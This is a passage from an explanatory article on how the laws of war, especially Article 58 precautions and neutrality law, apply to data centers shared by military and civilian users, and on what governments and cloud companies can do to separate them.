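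If an army rents servers in a data center that also houses a hospital's servers, the data center may become a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt point out in Just Security that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* therefore requires states to separate, compartmentalize or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

### Which state owes the duty?

If a country's own army uses a data center at home, that country is responsible for protecting civilians. Responsibility is less clear when an ally's forces use the site. No public evidence shows that American forces ran military AI at the Amazon sites in the UAE, but if they had, the UAE could have ordered Amazon to keep Emirati banks' servers in another building. The United States had no power over the banks, but it could have run its software elsewhere. Both states would probably have had a duty to act, but each would have had to take different measures.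 UNIDIR leaves open whether the state that hosts a data center, the state that benefits from it or the technology provider should provide added protection.

The rule has a gap when the country hosting the data is not at war. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted phone calls in the Netherlands. The Dutch government owed no duty of this kind because it was not a party to the conflict. Israel was a party, but Dutch civilians were not under its control, so it could have violated only the duty to avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas, which is not limited to areas the state controls.

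### Does the duty begin in peacetime?

The wording of Article 58 suggests that it does not apply in peacetime, because it refers to "the Parties to the conflict". But a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog explains that states must teach their armed forces about the Protocol in peacetime as well as in war. The drafters could have included the same reference to peacetime in Article 58.

But many of the measures will come too late if a government waits for a war to start them, because building a second data center takes years and copying a large archive can take days. In its 1987 commentary, the ICRC advises governments to think about civilians in peacetime, when they decide where to put barracks and depots. Zhou likewise treats the separation of military and civilian components as a task for peacetime. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, warn that peacetime decisions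 about where to put data centers and how well to protect them may determine the risks to civilians once fighting starts.

In *Taking care*, McKenzie and Massingham find it unclear how the duty to protect civilians applies to digital infrastructure, since defenders have to take most of the steps before any attack. They prefer a protective reading of the duty that covers more than attacks with direct physical effects.

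A state at peace probably does not violate Article 58 by letting its army and a hospital use the same data center. From the first day of a war, it may violate the article if it could feasibly change the arrangement and doesn't. Under this reading, a government could spend years making separation impossible and then truthfully say that it is not feasible. Lawyers who want to close this loophole can cite Article 1, which commits states to respect the Protocol "in all circumstances", but no court has applied that commitment to data centers.

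Ukraine's law kept government data out of public clouds until parliament changed it on February 17, 2022, only a week before Russia's full-scale invasion.

### What can a government feasibly do?

"Feasible" has the same meaning here as in the attacker's duties, so a government may consider the success of its own military operations. According to the 1987 commentary, precautions need not make ordinary life impossible, and a defender need not arrange its forces so conspicuously that the enemy benefits.

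Governments have several options, which they can combine.

| Measure | Benefit for civilians | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate military data center | An attack on the army's computers can spare civilian tenants | The army pays for capacity it may rarely need, and the site is an obvious target |
| Modular data centers for the armed forces | The army can keep its computing on bases, away from homes | They hold less than a large cloud site, and a fire can spread if they stand next to one |
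| Shared sites without health or banking data | An outage is less likely to injure people | Staff are still in danger, and other tenants may lose servers and files |
| Remote sites | Fewer neighbors are exposed to explosions and smoke | Tenants lose their services all the same |
| Copies elsewhere, including abroad | Records survive, and services return sooner | Copies do not protect staff, and someone must make them before the attack |

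South Korea keeps sensitive documents and operational plans in a separate Defense Integrated Data Center. Klonowska and Schmitt report that North Korean attacks on it did not affect civilian data or services. Those were hacking operations, but physical separation should help even more against a missile. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers that the US Defense Department can send to places with little infrastructure. It is not publicly known whether Amazon's Gulf sites had any separate military modules.

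The main objection to separation is that armies cannot match commercial computing on their own. Israel argues that big technology companies give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centers could not provide. UNIDIR thinks only commercial cloud providers can currently work at the necessary scale.

This is a good reason for an army to hire a cloud company, but a weaker reason to put the army's servers in the same building as a hospital's, because the company can set aside a separate building, as Microsoft and Amazon already do for the Pentagon. The main obstacle is cost. Sharing is cheaper because customers need extra capacity at different times, whereas machines reserved for an army may stand idle until a war. The United States can afford that, but a small country with one large data center may not. For that country, the feasible precaution might be to keep patient records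 somewhere else.

An army may legitimately spread its software over several sites so that it can survive an attack, and it can usually do so without choosing sites that hospitals depend on. The more such sites are available, the harder it is for the army to call separating military from civilian computing infeasible, even if it objects that separate computers are easier to find.

Distance adds little delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 500 kilometers through optical fiber and back. Network equipment adds to the delay, but a few more milliseconds hardly matter to an officer waiting for software to sort drone footage. The army would have more reason to worry that the enemy might cut the connection.

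Backups are often the cheapest precaution, yet governments neglect them even in peacetime. South Korea had protected its civilian records from fire less well than it had protected civilians from attacks on its military computers. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

Some governments make copying data harder, as Russia does by banning the storage of citizens' data abroad. This doesn't necessarily violate Article 58, since Russia is large enough for companies to keep copies elsewhere in the country. But if an enemy is attacking data centers across the country, and a friendly neighboring country has room for the data, the government should at least have to explain why an exception is not feasible.

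Governments and cloud companies could also strengthen physical defenses. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends dispersing data centers, treating them as critical infrastructure and protecting them against more than cyberattacks. Dispersal would help, but designating a data center as critical infrastructure would not change its status under humanitarian law. UNIDIR warns that data centers are hard to hide and extremely costly to secure against physical attack. Anti-drone nets do not endanger people nearby, but an air defense battery is itself a military objective. A government that places one beside a data center may protect the building from drones while giving the enemy a lawful target next to it.

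### What if the defender fails?

In the Galić case, the trial judges said that one side's failure to keep civilians away from military objectives does not release the attacker from the rules on distinction and proportionality. Even if American or Emirati officials had carelessly mixed military and banking work at the Amazon sites, Iran would still have had to verify its target and weigh the expected civilian harm.

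Some governments and lawyers would loosen the limits on an attacker when the defender has put civilians at risk. The British military manual treats a defender's decision to do so as a factor in the attacker's favor when judging proportionality. Supporters argue that a defender would otherwise gain protection by breaking the law. But the technicians and patients who might die did not make the defender's decision. Article 51(8) of the Protocol also expressly preserves the attacker's duties toward civilians when the enemy uses them as shields, so it would be odd if mere carelessness reduced those duties.

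Using human shields is a more serious violation than neglecting precautions. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, it involves deliberately putting civilians and military objectives together to prevent an attack. An army does this if it leaves its own working site for a busy data center because it believes the enemy won't risk killing the 60 technicians there, but not if it rents space there because the space is cheap. The motive can be hard to prove without orders or messages that reveal it. The distinction matters to commanders because the Rome Statute makes using human shields a war crime but has no separate crime of failing to take precautions under Article 58.

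The law is less clear if the army tries to deter an attack by keeping its software alongside patient records instead of using people as shields. Servers are not human shields, because the ban was written for civilians whose presence protects a place, though patients in a distant hospital may die if the servers are destroyed. Deliberately mixing military software with patient records probably violates Article 58 if the army had a feasible alternative. If the army puts its software in the hospital's own basement, it may also violate a separate rule against using medical units to shield military objectives.

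### Servers in a country that is not at war

In 2022, Ukraine moved critical government and banking data to other European countries, out of reach of most Russian attacks. A purely civilian copy stored abroad is a civilian object in a country outside the war. Estonia went further in peacetime and set up a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which agreed by treaty to treat the premises as inviolable. However, the treaty would not bind a country at war with Estonia.

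Military data is more complicated because of the law of neutrality, which regulates relations between states at war and states that stay out of it. Under Hague Convention V of 1907, the main neutrality treaty for war on land, a state at war may not set up a "wireless telegraphy station or other apparatus" on neutral territory to communicate with its forces, and the neutral state must not allow it to. But the neutral state does not have to stop either side from using telephone or telegraph cables owned by it or by private companies. If it restricts their use, it must treat both sides alike.

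A server hall that an army builds in a neutral country to communicate with its troops resembles the forbidden station. If the army instead sends messages through an ordinary internet provider, the rule on cables is the closer comparison. Renting commercial servers to choose artillery targets falls between the two, because the service is open to any customer but the servers do much more than carry messages.

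The *Tallinn Manual* says a neutral state may not knowingly let a party exercise "belligerent rights" from computers on its territory. Launching a cyberattack from a server there would count, but it is less clear whether storing intelligence or analyzing drone footage would. The neutral government may not know about the work, because cloud companies don't normally tell it what their customers are running.

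Lawyers also disagree about how strict neutrality must be. Several European states have sent weapons to Ukraine, which traditional law forbids neutral governments from doing. The United States has long argued for "qualified neutrality", under which a state may help the victim of an unlawful attack without joining the war. On that view, hosting Ukrainian military data would be a fairly modest form of help. Critics reply that each government will decide for itself which side is the victim.

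If a neutral state allows a serious violation, the injured side should first demand that the state end it. Under the traditional law, if the neutral state cannot or will not act, the injured side may take the steps needed to end the violation itself. Many lawyers think the UN Charter now rules out using force for this unless the attacker also has a valid claim of self-defense. Hosting an army's files would rarely support such a claim. The data center would still have to be a military objective. In the ICRC's view, even a single strike on it would start an armed conflict with the host country.

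A government that moves its army's computing abroad may shift some of the danger from its own civilians to foreign ones. It could avoid this by sending hospital and tax records abroad and keeping the targeting software at home.

### What can companies do?

Companies are not parties to a conflict, so Article 58 does not bind them. Their employees can still commit or assist war crimes, and Zhou warns that companies working closely with armed forces face legal risks if their products facilitate violations. The ICRC has advised technology companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services, according to The Record. It also wants them to separate military from civilian infrastructure, physically or technically, and to inform employees about the risks.

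Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, suggest that companies label military workloads with metadata. A cloud company could then program its systems to run labeled work only in certain buildings, so it would know which sites were purely civilian and could keep them that way. Labels alone would not protect civilians, and neither would technical separation inside one building, such as different passwords and virtual machines, because a missile would destroy military and civilian servers alike.

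Hickey and colleagues accept that separation is often not feasible at present. When a government buys an ordinary commercial product, the company may be able to distinguish military from civilian use only at the level of the individual user. That might be a reasonable excuse for a soldier's email account, but it is less convincing for a large contract to run targeting software, because the company knows what it is selling.

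They also recommend telling potential adversaries about a site's civilian role and the harm an attack could cause. An attacker who has received this information can hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. A company could say, for example, that a site supports emergency care for two million people, without publishing every customer's name. But if it makes such statements only about its civilian sites, attackers may infer that its other sites do military work. The information could also help an attacker who wants to hurt civilians. And one false statement would give attackers a reason to distrust all the others.

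A company could also limit the danger through its contracts, by specifying which buildings an army may use, requiring notice before the army starts new kinds of work, and reserving the right to move or suspend the army's work in wartime. Some US government contracts restrict this right by requiring contractors to keep essential services running in a crisis, so a company has to negotiate these terms before it signs.

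Microsoft's treatment of Unit 8200 shows that a cloud company can cut off a military customer. *When Data Retention Kills Civilians* (Katsoni, 2026) explains that the decision came amid reports about mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft was therefore not mainly trying to protect its buildings, but a company that can cut off a customer for misuse can presumably also tell it to move to another site.

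Companies have some leverage over host governments too. Hickey and colleagues note that many investment treaties require a host state to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments. If a foreign cloud company's data center burned down and the host had failed to protect it adequately, the company might therefore bring a claim, although national security exceptions could defeat the claim.

### The digital emblem

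The ICRC is planning a digital emblem, an online counterpart of the red cross that software could read and cryptographically verify as genuine. Hospitals and certain humanitarian organizations would be able to use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chartered a working group on the emblem in July 2025, and a prototype deployment was announced in July 2026.

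The emblem would do little for most of a commercial data center. A bank or a cloud company could not display it, because it signals protection that only certain organizations have. An attacker could still lawfully destroy a building that an army uses, even if some servers inside carried the emblem. The emblem might also help malicious hackers find a hospital's systems, though painting a red cross on a hospital roof carries a similar risk.

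Marking hospital systems could be more useful to the defender. A cloud company could find the marked systems automatically and keep military work out of the same buildings. This would help where a hospital buys its computing through another firm and the cloud company does not know that patients depend on the servers.

### Calls for clearer rules

Under current law, no exception protects a data center that meets the test for a military objective. The digital rights organization SMEX says data centers should not be considered lawful targets, which is too broad as a description of that law. Its call for a "firewall" between military and civilian use, through both government regulation and company policies, is more convincing. A firewall would make civilian sites safer but leave purely military ones with little protection beyond the protection owed to their staff and neighbors.

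Governments could create a special status for data centers that stay civilian, modeled on the 1999 protocol on cultural property. The protocol gives enhanced protection to important sites if the state that controls them declares that it will not use them for military purposes. A similar register could list data centers that serve hospitals or aid agencies. These declarations would be hard to check. An inspector can see whether there are soldiers in a museum, but would need access to a cloud company's internal records to find out whether an army was using its servers.

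No such treaty is close, and current proposals are more modest. The ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement delivered at a United Nations forum in July, asks governments to develop a shared understanding of the risks of using civilian data centers for military purposes and to identify practical ways to protect them. UNIDIR wants states and companies to clarify who is responsible for assessing and reducing these risks. It and the UN human rights office are also preparing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. The intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization's *Civilian Digital Ecosystems at the Core* (2026) argues that humanitarian law's protection of civilian infrastructure must extend to digital systems.

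At an international Red Cross conference in October 2024, states affirmed the general principle that humanitarian law protects civilians against the risks of digital operations in armed conflict. But that principle does not settle whether an army may rent servers next to a hospital's.

More detailed guidance may come from the Global IHL Initiative, which Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched with the ICRC. By mid-August 2026, 118 states had joined, according to the initiative's *Humanity in war* page. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC lead its work on digital technology. In April they published a draft meant to guide states in applying existing law, and they planned to finish it by the end of the year. Joining the initiative does not commit a government to stop its army from using shared data centers.
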